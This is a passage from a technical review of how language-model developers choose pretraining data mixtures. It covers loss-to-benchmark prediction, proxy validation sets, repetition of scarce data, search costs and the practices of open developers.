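The researchers began with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one 154M-parameter model beat guessing by 10 points. They then fitted the curve to models with up to 1.4B parameters and used it to predict the error rates of a 6.9B model. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a percentage of the true error rate.

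| Training set | Average of 17 tasks | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.1% | 79.6% | 29.0% | 15.0% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 25.7% | 5.2% | 14.4% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 82.0% | 26.1% | 16.6% |

The predictions are very accurate for the average across tasks but poor for single tasks. If the true error rate on HellaSwag were 30%, a relative error of 80% would put the prediction at 54% or 6%. Errors in opposite directions probably cancel in the average. The accuracy of the average also depends on the 1.4B model, because without it in the fit, the prediction error for RedPajama rises from 0.05% to 10.6%.

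Gadre and colleagues claim only that loss predicts benchmark scores among models trained on the same data. Their work supports using loss to plan a larger model on a mixture the developer has already chosen, which is a different problem from choosing the mixture.

### When the training data change

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested what moves the curve. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, and changed one factor at a time. For each checkpoint they compared the loss on ordinary validation text with the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The points followed a curve of the form

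answer loss = K × (validation loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given data could reach on the two kinds of text, and K and κ are fitted. E₁ and E₂ depend on the training data, so changing the data can move the whole curve.

In the experiments, model size, context length and optimiser settings barely changed the relationship between validation loss and benchmark performance. Changing the tokenizer or replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different design, also had little effect. Changing the training data changed it substantially, even though the researchers always measured validation loss on the same outside text. Here are three of their Llama-type models with 417M parameters, each after about 8 billion tokens of training.

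| Training data | Validation loss, average of five sets | Loss on SlimPajama | Loss on RefinedWeb | Loss on benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 3.72 | 3.74 | 4.04 |
| The Pile without copyrighted text | 3.41 | 3.49 | 3.77 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 3.57 | 3.82 | 4.78 |

The model trained on the Pile has the lowest average validation loss, but its loss on the answers is 0.64 higher than that of the FineWeb-Edu model. The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models tie on validation loss but differ by 0.74 in loss on the answers. For comparison, using Mamba instead of Llama with the same data changes the loss on the answers by at most 0.16 at this size.

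Most of the gap comes from MMLU, where the FineWeb-Edu model's loss is 2.24 and the others' are 4.46 and 5.33. FineWeb-Edu's educational web pages suit MMLU's exam questions. On HellaSwag and PIQA, the C4 model has the lowest loss. The ranking also depends on the validation text. The best model has the highest loss on SlimPajama, while loss on RefinedWeb puts all three models in the right order, although a random ranking would do that one time in six.

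This is a severe test because the researchers replaced the whole training set. Two mixtures of the same seven domains have much more in common, so the curve probably moves less between them. The outcome here is also a loss, not a benchmark score. The formula fits even benchmarks on which the model never does better than guessing, so a good fit doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed the models of Gadre and colleagues on all 46 tasks. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, accuracy got worse as loss fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed mostly noise or no trend. Some of these tasks were too hard for models of this size, so the share with a predictable trend might be higher for larger models.

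How models compare at a given loss can depend on the text used to measure it. When loss was measured on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When loss was measured for the same models on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared far better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models were ahead with one validation text and behind with the other. A likely reason is that C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it has a higher loss on code than its general ability would suggest. It therefore does better on other tasks than a RedPajama model with the same loss on code.

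Test details also matter. That study and the DataDecide experiments share ten tasks, and on three of them the two sets of models showed clearly different trends. CommonsenseQA accuracy rose and fell in one set of results but improved steadily in the other, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend among the DataDecide models because their losses covered too narrow a range.

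From these findings, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Small-Scale Experiments* that two models with equal loss have about the same abilities if their pretraining data are the same, so a researcher can compare designs by loss alone. They checked this with two placements of the transformer's normalisation layers, and both designs followed the same trend on several easy tasks. They exclude research on data from this rule because "changing the data breaks the perplexity–capability correspondence".

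The rule has exceptions in both directions. In the *Nexus* experiments, a new training algorithm raised accuracy by about 3 points with the same data and nearly the same pretraining loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a single curve for models of many sizes whose developers had extended a limited dataset by repeating or paraphrasing it. Repeating or paraphrasing text changes the data but leaves the topics mostly the same, which may be why the curve did not shift.

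The choice of validation text can also matter when tuning settings other than the data mixture. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a large model, the developers first tuned the batch size by loss on held-out training documents, the obvious validation text. They then halved the recommended batch size in a test run of 2 trillion tokens, and the average benchmark score rose from 63.98% to 64.44%. Ranking models by that loss agreed with ranking them by benchmark score only 42% of the time. Agreement was 87% with selected web text, 93% with selected benchmark text and 94% with selected code. Some of the improvement with code was guaranteed in advance, because the developers had picked the code sets for their agreement with programming benchmarks.

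### Weighting the tokens

If averaging the loss over all tokens hides the informative ones, as in the earlier example of a 100-token question and answer, one remedy is to weight the tokens. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) first showed that the problem arises with ordinary mixtures. They trained two series of models on the same sources in different proportions, and with equal compute the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

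Their method multiplies the loss on each token of a validation text by a weight, then converts the weighted average into a predicted score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing. A small language model, frozen except for one added layer, assigns the weights. Training alternated between fitting the curve with the weights fixed and adjusting the weights to bring the predictions closer to the models' real scores. The validation text had only 550 examples, drawn from the benchmarks. The researchers fitted the method to the smaller of over 50 open models and predicted the scores of the larger ones. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error.

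| Benchmark | Weighted tokens | All tokens equally | Correct answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |

Weighting helped on every benchmark except HellaSwag. The loss on correct answers was the worst predictor of scores on every benchmark, although it had predicted them well among small models from a single project. Ge and colleagues suggest that each model's training data biases its probabilities at the answer position, which would make that loss hard to compare between models from different makers.

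They then applied the method to their two series with different mixtures and reported an error of about 1 point, which would be accurate enough to help choose mixtures. However, the fitting data included early checkpoints from both series, so the method was predicting the later progress of mixtures already in that data, while a developer needs predictions for a new mixture.

### Writing new validation text

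Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, keep the loss as a plain average and replace the text. The researchers, at Ant Group, grouped 16 benchmarks into six domains: knowledge, basic mathematics, intermediate mathematics, code generation, code completion and reasoning. For each domain, they built a validation set in four steps:

1. A language model reads the benchmark questions and lists the concepts and kinds of reasoning they require.
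2. A search tool finds passages about each concept in a large collection of web text.
3. A second language model discards the passages that aren't relevant.
4. A language model rewrites the rest as explanations, questions and worked solutions at several levels of difficulty.

The result is 86,102 samples that cover the benchmarks' subject matter without copying their format. Sun and colleagues measured the loss of open models from many developers on these samples. For each domain, they fitted an S-shaped curve with two adjustable constants that relates loss to the average score on that domain's benchmarks. The mean squared error across the six domains was 0.00151, a typical error of about 3.9 points. This error was measured on the same models used to fit the curves, not on held-out models, but curves with only two constants are unlikely to overfit much.

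They also tested which steps matter, in the knowledge domain only.

| Validation text | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.00067 | 2.6 points |
| Retrieved web passages, not rewritten | 0.00231 | 4.8 points |
| Benchmark questions with the answers filled in | 0.00729 | 8.5 points |

Loss on the benchmark's own text was the worst predictor of benchmark scores. Some models may have trained on the questions, which would lower their loss without a matching gain in ability. Questions are also short and share a fixed format, so part of the loss on them reflects how familiar a model is with that format. In a related test, a validation set built from one mathematics benchmark predicted mathematics scores less well than a set built from three.

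The experiment closest to the problem of choosing mixtures is a training run of 2 trillion tokens in which Sun and colleagues raised the proportion of synthetic text halfway through. The relation between ordinary validation loss and benchmark scores jumped at the switch, so a curve fitted to the first half was useless for the second. The relation for the SuperValid loss did not change. This is encouraging, because choosing mixtures by loss requires a relation that holds when the mixture changes. But this is only one run with one change of mixture, and the SuperValid text is itself synthetic, so it may be unusually well suited to a switch towards synthetic data.

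In another test, the researchers trained three models with different designs and data mixtures. The SuperValid loss tracked the models' benchmark scores, but ordinary loss and the token-weighting method of Ge and colleagues did not. The comparison put token weighting at a disadvantage, because the researchers learned the weights from two training runs instead of dozens of models.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their text comes from the same benchmarks whose scores it predicts, so it shares any gaps in their coverage. They also measured loss per token with each model's own tokenizer, so two models that predict a passage equally well can have different losses. For example, if both have a total loss of 60 on a passage, but one tokenizer splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their losses per token are 3.0 and 2.4. Huang and colleagues and Ge and colleagues avoided this problem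 by dividing by the number of characters instead. It doesn't arise when a developer compares mixtures, because all the candidates use the same tokenizer.

An error of 3.9 points is small next to the score differences between open models of very different sizes, but it is larger than most of the differences between reasonable mixtures in the full-size comparisons, which were often under 3 points. The method might still rank one developer's mixtures correctly, because errors they all share would cancel, but nobody has tested it on a set of models that differ only in their mixture. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), earlier attempts to predict scores also hadn't covered reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

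### From correlations to training data

In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) used existing models to choose training text. They measured the losses of 90 models from a public leaderboard on pages from tens of thousands of websites. For each site, they calculated how strongly the models' losses correlated with their benchmark scores, and they selected training pages from the sites with the strongest correlations.

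Model size is less of a problem for this use, because larger models have lower losses on nearly every site. Size therefore raises all the correlations and does much less to explain why one site has a higher correlation than another. The researchers then trained 160M-parameter models on the selected text. On all eight benchmarks these models beat models trained on text chosen by an older selection method, and they matched models trained on text chosen by the DataComp-LM filter, the simple classifier whose examples of good text included OpenHermes.

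This is better evidence than a correlation alone, because the researchers trained new models on the data that the correlations favoured. But they were choosing websites and pages, and the new models were far smaller than the ones used to compute the correlations. They also trained the new models on the texts whose losses track scores, whereas a proxy dataset is kept out of training.

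## What is traded away in choosing a proxy

Loss on a proxy dataset can track benchmark scores well and still be a bad thing to minimise. The dataset may cover only some of the abilities the developer wants, or resemble the tests so closely that a good score on them means little. The mixture that gives the lowest loss may need more text from a small source than exists. Finding that mixture also uses compute that could have trained the final model for longer.

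### Breadth

Different kinds of text help on different benchmarks, so a mixture fitted to one benchmark usually does somewhat worse on others. When Wettig and colleagues fitted mixtures of web pages to MMLU and HellaSwag, extra pages on science and technology helped on MMLU, while extra tutorials helped on HellaSwag. The same trade-off can occur within one benchmark. *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) grouped documents into about 20 clusters by meaning and searched for a separate mixture for each of three MMLU subject areas. It lists three clusters as especially important for the humanities questions and two for the science questions, with only one cluster on both lists.

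The conflict is sharper between everyday English and the harder skills of code and mathematics. *Decouple Searching from Training* compares mixtures of seven datasets covering all three areas. Each row below is a 1.7B model trained on 50 billion tokens of a mixture. DeMix, the paper's method, merges models to imitate training on mixtures. The average score is the plain mean of the scores in the three areas. The last column is the model's average rank across the areas, with each rank measured against 96 reference models trained on random mixtures, so lower is better.

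| Mixture chosen by | General | Code | Maths | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 59.0 | 18.3 | 9.6 | 29.0 | 36.7 |
| Hand-set rule | 58.1 | 24.6 | 14.2 | 32.3 | 42.3 |
| RegMix | 59.2 | 20.1 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| CLIMB | 58.7 | 21.1 | 16.1 | 32.0 | 27.7 |
| DeMix, 56 candidates | 58.6 | 21.8 | 19.3 | 33.2 | 29.3 |
| DeMix, 224 candidates | 58.8 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 32.3 | 24.0 |

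The general scores span about one point, while the maths scores differ by a factor of two. Averaging the ranks hides this difference in spread. The RegMix mixture came 2nd on the general benchmarks and the hand-set one 94th, although only 1.1 points separate them. The hand-set mixture is the worst of the six by average rank, but by average score it is level with the DeMix mixture that has the best average rank. A developer who wants several abilities therefore has to decide how much weight to give a point of each, and using a summary score sets those weights whether or not the developer has considered them.

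Choosing a mixture by its loss on several targets also requires deciding how to weight them. Shukor and colleagues use a separate law to predict the loss on each target, then minimise the sum of these predictions, with larger weights for the targets that matter more. Adding targets can raise the loss on the main one only slightly. When Belenki and colleagues added the training domains to their question-answering target, the loss on question answering rose by 0.03.

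The weight each benchmark gets can also be accidental. *Olmix* averages the loss over its 52 tasks and counts each MMLU subject and each programming language as a separate task, so a benchmark with ten parts counts ten times as much as one with a single part. *HERMES* (Qiao, Min and colleagues, 2026) averages within four families of tasks first, which stops the family with the most tests from dominating.

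Another protection is a minimum share for every domain, like the 1% that Shukor and colleagues gave Wikipedia by hand. Under the additive law with exponents of 0.5, as in the earlier two-domain example, reserving a share f for a domain that doesn't help lower the proxy loss would multiply the mixture term by 1/√(1 − f). A 5% minimum would raise that term by about 2.6%, and a 10% minimum by about 5.4%.

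The gain elsewhere can be much larger, because the first tokens from a domain help most. Suppose the second target is code, the rest of the mixture contributes 0.6 to the sum in the denominator, and the reserved domain has C = 1. A 5% minimum then lowers the mixture term for code from 1.67 to 1.24.

*Olmix* uses a softer version, a penalty of λ × KL(p‖p₀) that grows as the mixture p moves away from the token-proportional mixture p₀. The mixture found without the penalty had the lowest predicted loss. But among the 1B models trained on the resulting mixtures, the one whose mixture was chosen with the strongest penalty tested (λ = 0.05) had the lowest actual loss on the main target. The extra gain that the formula predicted further from p₀ was probably mostly fitting error.

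### Closeness to the benchmarks

Loss on text that resembles the benchmarks tends to track benchmark scores better than loss on other text does. The SuperValid samples are an example, written by a language model around the concepts in the benchmark questions. But if a developer chooses a mixture because it does well on HellaSwag, a high HellaSwag score is weak evidence that the model is good at anything else.

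Fitting mixture weights to benchmark-like text is very different from training on the test questions, which lets a model memorise the answers. Mixture weights hold too little information for that. Seven weights in steps of 1% have about 1.7 billion possible settings, which is 31 bits, and even 288 weights in steps of 1% carry only about 315 bits. MMLU's answer key, with four options for each of 14,042 questions, holds 28,084 bits. Fitting the weights can still favour a mixture that happens to suit one particular set of questions.

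If one of the training domains contains copies of the test questions, small models trained on more of that domain will do better on the test, and the search will raise the domain's weight. To prevent this, developers have to remove the test questions from the training text before the search starts.

The most common safeguard is to search on one set of questions and report scores on another. Diao and colleagues searched with the validation questions of PIQA, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, then reported scores on the test questions and on three benchmarks they had not used in the search. Their model beat a 1B model trained on a RegMix mixture by an average of 1.2 points on the benchmarks used in the search and 0.9 points on the other three, so most of the advantage carried over.

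All six of those benchmarks are short tests of common sense or school science, so they are weak evidence about other abilities. When Diao and colleagues trained a 950M model for longer on the same mixture, it beat Meta's slightly larger Llama 3.2 on ten of twelve benchmarks. The two exceptions were RACE, a reading test, and LAMBADA. The models differ in too many ways to show that the mixture caused these exceptions, but we would expect this pattern if the search had neglected reading.

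Belenki and colleagues used a stricter safeguard by fitting their mixture to four benchmarks and testing it on ten others. *Olmix* has no such separation, so its reported gains show that the search works but not how far those gains extend to other benchmarks. *Decouple Searching from Training* describes only one suite of nine benchmarks, apparently used for both the search and the final comparison.

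### Scarce text

The assumption of unlimited text hardly mattered in Shukor and colleagues' runs of 150 billion tokens. In a run of 1 trillion tokens, their OpenHermes mixture would use 135 billion tokens of StackExchange, more than six times the 21 billion available, and their average-loss mixture would go through Wikipedia seven times.

Earlier experiments on single datasets found that about four passes over the data do almost no harm, and many developers treat this as a limit. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, published by researchers at Apple in May 2026, found that a scarce domain inside a mixture tolerates much more repetition. The researchers trained over 2,000 models, with 101M to 805M parameters, on mixtures of a small target dataset and plentiful general text. In the main experiments, the target was 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German and the general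 text was English. Other experiments used mathematics, scientific papers, Wikipedia or high-quality web pages as the target.

If a target dataset has D_target distinct tokens and makes up a share h of a run of D tokens, the model sees it r = h × D / D_target times. When r was too high, the loss on German first fell and then rose sharply, because the model was memorising. This began at the same r whether the repetition came from a large share or a small dataset.

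The best number of passes, r, grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. For 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5% for the 101M model and 1.9% for the 539M model. Since the researchers trained each model on about 100 tokens per parameter, both shares work out at roughly 20 passes over the German data. Larger models began to overfit sooner but still reached a lower loss. The researchers attribute the difference from single-dataset training to the general text, which keeps supplying fresh tokens and so holds back memorisation.

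Their law gives repeated tokens a declining value. The effective amount of target text is

D_T = D_target × (1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

where r₁ is a fitted constant. If r₁ is 10, four passes are worth about 3.6 passes of fresh text, 20 passes are worth 9.5, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 11. The total effective data is D_eff = (1 − h)D + τD_T, where τ measures how much a target token is worth compared with a general one. For a fixed model size, the predicted loss on the target is E + A/D_eff^α + γh, and the best share is the h that minimises it.

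The researchers measured the effect of a wrong share by how many fewer tokens the best mixture would have needed to reach the same loss. If a run of 10 billion tokens ends at a loss that the best mixture reached after 7.4 billion, 26% of its tokens were wasted.

| Formula used to choose the share | Median waste | Mean waste |
|---|---|---|
| New law | 26% | 34% |
| Repeated tokens lose value through a decaying exponent | 31% | 41% |
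| No distinction between domains | 47% | 59% |
| Repeated tokens count as new | 88% | 73% |

The last row is modelled on the law of Shukor and colleagues. It is so bad partly because the researchers made the target datasets very small. Reading StackExchange 1.3 times, as one of the 7B models did, would not waste anything like that much. The new law's lead over the formula in the second row is also modest. And it extrapolates less well to bigger models than to longer training. It explained 95% of the variation in German loss when the researchers fitted it to the first half of training and predicted the second half, but only 65% when they predicted the largest model from smaller ones. (Both figures give more weight to runs with heavy repetition.)

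With two scarce domains, the researchers found that weights proportional to the domains' sizes gave a lower average loss than equal weights when both domains were very small, but equal weights did better when there was more of both. They then used the two-dataset law to choose the number of passes for each domain separately, 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for scientific papers. That mixture beat the best proportional one they could find by trial. The number of passes need not be exact, since a wide range of values came within 10% of the best use of compute.

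These figures all concern loss on the repeated domain. A proxy like OpenHermes is outside the training mixture and benefits only indirectly from extra passes over StackExchange, so the number of passes that minimizes loss on it is probably lower. The experiments also didn't measure benchmark scores.

*Olmix* deals with scarce domains by capping how many times their data can be repeated. If domain j has N_j tokens, the run uses R tokens and the cap is k passes, then that domain's weight can't exceed kN_j/R. In a 1-trillion-token run with k = 4, StackExchange's weight could be at most 8.4%, compared with 13.5% in the OpenHermes mixture. In 1B models, applying the cap only when choosing the final mixture gave a loss of 0.765 bits per byte, while applying it to the small search runs as well gave 0.786, probably because those runs then explored fewer mixtures.

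A scarce source is only worth repeating if it adds something the plentiful text lacks. This may be why Li and colleagues found that adding curated sources to C4, RefinedWeb or RedPajama's portion of Common Crawl raised scores, while adding them to DataComp-LM's own filtered web text lowered scores on average. DataComp-LM's filter already favours pages resembling OpenHermes and Reddit explanations, so Wikipedia and StackExchange may have had little left to add. The researchers tried only one mixing ratio, the one used for the first LLaMA models, so a much smaller share of curated text might still have helped.

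### The cost of the search

Shukor and colleagues estimate the compute for a run as 6 × parameters × tokens. Their 160 small runs took about 2.5 × 10²² operations and one 7B run took 6.3 × 10²¹, so the search used about as much compute as four 7B runs. With that compute they could have trained four more 7B models, each on a different sensible mixture, and kept the best one.

The search makes more sense for a larger final model, because it uses the same compute whatever the model's size. For a 70B model trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would be 0.4% of the compute. The search is worthwhile when the better mixture saves at least as much compute as the search used. If the 27% saving in training steps that Ye and colleagues found at 1B held for larger models, a training run would need about 9 × 10²² operations to save as much compute as a search of this size uses. That is about the compute needed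 to train a 7B model on 2.2 trillion tokens.

Most of that search may have been unnecessary. Under the additive law, the best mixture is the same at every model size, so in principle one size is enough. Training 24 mixtures at the smallest size, 412M parameters, would have taken about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, or a fifth of one 7B run. The risk is that mixture rankings from small models are less reliable on some targets, especially question answering and mathematics.

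Some methods for choosing a mixture also become impractical as the number of domains grows. *Olmix* recommends three runs per domain plus three, which comes to 771 runs for 256 domains and about 196,000 for 65,000 domains. Qiao and colleagues labelled their documents at several levels of detail, with up to 130,000 groups, and ruled out regressions and mixture laws at that scale. Instead, they weighted 256 coarse groups equally or with DoReMi's weights, and varied how they sampled pages within each group. With about 65,000 subgroups, taking the highest-quality 30% of pages in each raised the average score by 2.5 points compared with sampling evenly across subgroups. A similar comparison with 130,000 subgroups showed no gain, possibly because the typical subgroup had shrunk from 2,271 documents to 429, which may leave too few pages to choose from.

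Developers also have to repeat the search when their data changes. *Olmix* avoids most of this work by keeping the relative weights of unchanged domains fixed. Suppose three domains have weights of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the developer adds a fourth. *Olmix* treats the old three as a single domain and searches only for how to split the weight between that domain and the new one. If the best split is 40% old and 60% new, the final mixture is 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

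The researchers tested this on a sequence of five updates that started from 24 topics of web text and ended with 64 domains. They added code, then added scientific sources, revised the science PDFs among them, removed a mathematics dataset and finally split the PDFs into topics. The table shows how much each strategy lowered the average loss on benchmark answers, relative to token-proportional weights, in 1B models trained on 100 billion tokens.

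| Strategy | Small runs | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| New search after every update | 832 | 12.2% |
| Keep all unaffected weights | 216 | 11.6% |
| Keep most, search again for closely related domains | 272 | 12.0% |
| New search after every update, with fewer runs | 216–272 | 10.8% |

Keeping the old weights works less well when the new domain helps with the same tasks as an old one. When the researchers added a large set of code, the best weight for the web topic "software development" changed considerably, while the other topics' relative weights hardly moved. Searching again for the weights of both the code and that topic recovered much of what was lost by keeping the old weights. *Olmix* has no automatic way to find such overlaps, so the developer has to spot them.

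Reusing weights saves little computation in absolute terms. A 30M-parameter model trained on 3 billion tokens, the standard small run in *Olmix*, takes 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. If all 832 runs were that size, they would take about three quarters as many operations as one 1B run. Reusing weights would save much more if the search needed larger models. With 1.7B models trained on 2 billion tokens each, 832 runs would take 1.7 × 10²² operations, nearly three times as many as Shukor and colleagues' 7B model.

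### Searching on benchmark scores

A developer can also skip the proxy dataset and choose the mixture directly by benchmark accuracy. This avoids having to assume that lower loss leads to higher scores, but small models often score close to guessing.

Diao and colleagues, at NVIDIA, solved this by starting from models that were already capable. They pretrained models of 62M, 350M and 1B parameters on 10 trillion tokens and used the search only to choose the text for a further stage of training. In the first round, they continued training the 350M model on 64 mixtures and measured accuracy on the validation questions. They fitted a tree-based regression to the results, used it to pick 32 more mixtures, trained on those and refitted it. In a third round, they tried 16 more. The later rounds therefore tested mixtures closer to the good ones, whereas RegMix draws all its mixtures at random.

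With the chosen mixture, the 1B model averaged 60.4% on six benchmarks after 40 billion further tokens, compared with 59.4% for RegMix, 59.2% for DoReMi and 57.9% for random selection. The DoReMi model had slightly lower perplexity than this model on both Wikipedia and LAMBADA text, so choosing between the two by perplexity would have picked the one with the lower benchmark average. Doubling the number of search runs raised the average from 60.4% to 61.1%. The search itself may be practical, but pretraining a 350M model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 2.1 × 10²² operations, nearly as many as Shukor and colleagues' whole search. A company that already has such models needs no extra computation for this step.

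A mixture chosen for continued training may also be wrong for training from scratch. For continued training, Diao and colleagues found mixtures that put most of the weight on a few clusters. When they repeated the search for models trained from scratch, the best mixture was more even, and they suggest that a new model needs more varied text.

DeMix imitates each candidate mixture by averaging models instead of training a new one. It trains one base model on 50 billion tokens of general text, then continues training a separate copy on each of the seven datasets, with general text still making up half of each copy's tokens. To imitate a mixture of 60% mathematics and 40% code, it averages the parameters of those two copies in the same proportions. If a parameter is 0.60 in the mathematics copy and 0.45 in the code copy, it becomes 0.54 in the merged model. Averaging separately pretrained models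 can give nonsense, but these copies share a starting point and their parameters move by only about 10%.

Testing a merged model on the benchmarks takes about 0.3 GPU-hours, compared with 46 to train a 1.7B search model on 2 billion tokens. The researchers checked the merged models against the 96 reference models, each trained on a real mixture. With copies trained on 30 billion tokens each, or 210 billion in all, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 over general, code and maths benchmarks. Ordinary small runs with about the same total compute reached 0.53 and needed 1,344 billion tokens to match the merged models.

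The merged models were worse at telling the best mixtures apart. Among the top quarter, the average correlation fell to 0.59, and on the general benchmarks it was zero. The general scores vary so little that this may not matter much, but a search that ranks candidates by those scores will be guided partly by noise.

The risk of fitting noise is greater here because more candidates take almost no extra compute. With 1.7B models, DeMix's average rank improved from 29.3 to 24.0 as the researchers increased the number of candidates from 56 to 224, then worsened to 27.7 with 448. They suggest that the larger search had started to overfit. However, when they trained 8B models on the same mixtures, the one from 448 candidates had the best average rank of all, so the decline at 1.7B may have been noise. At 8B, three of DeMix's four mixtures ranked slightly better than CLIMB's best (30.0), and the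 one from 56 candidates ranked slightly worse (31.3).

### What open developers do

Developers that publish their methods choose mixtures in quite different ways. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed *Olmix* while building Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7B and 32B parameters, and used its basic method throughout. The published comparisons only cover models of up to 1B parameters, and the researchers list larger tests as future work. Ai2 wrote in its February 2026 announcement of *Olmix* that many practitioners still end up adjusting the mixture by hand, with little way to tell whether they could have done better.

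*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an 8-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text and how its sources were weighted to train the Comma models. The team trained a 1.7B-parameter model on each source alone for 28 billion tokens and scored it on tasks that give a signal early in training. The amount of text in a source was a poor guide to its quality, so they combined the test results with rules of thumb to set the weights. They repeated StackExchange, arXiv and openly licensed web pages six times, used court decisions and old books once, and kept only a quarter of a library of biology texts.

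StackExchange ended up with 13.5% of the tokens, which happens to be its share in Shukor and colleagues' OpenHermes mixture. For the longer, 2-trillion-token run, the team repeated the whole mixture, so the model was trained on StackExchange 12 times, three times the old rule of thumb but within the range found useful in Apple's later experiments. Testing each source alone takes little compute and is easy to understand, but it can't show how sources complement each other, and the earlier fits suggest that this matters.

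According to *Decouple Searching from Training*, another common strategy is to train mid-sized models, such as 8B, on a limited number of mixtures for around 100 billion tokens each. One such run takes 4.8 × 10²¹ operations, so Shukor and colleagues' search budget would cover five. This strategy compares a few mixtures fairly reliably but can't explore many.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), by the makers of the open SmolLM models, also starts from experiments, and one of its headings is "Every big model starts with a small ablation". An ablation is a test that changes one part of the recipe and keeps the rest. *Decouple Searching from Training* cites the playbook for the view that very small search models are unreliable guides to mathematics and code. The playbook also warns that published reports show only what worked. This applies to mixtures too, since a team that tried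 a proxy and dropped it would have little reason to write about it.
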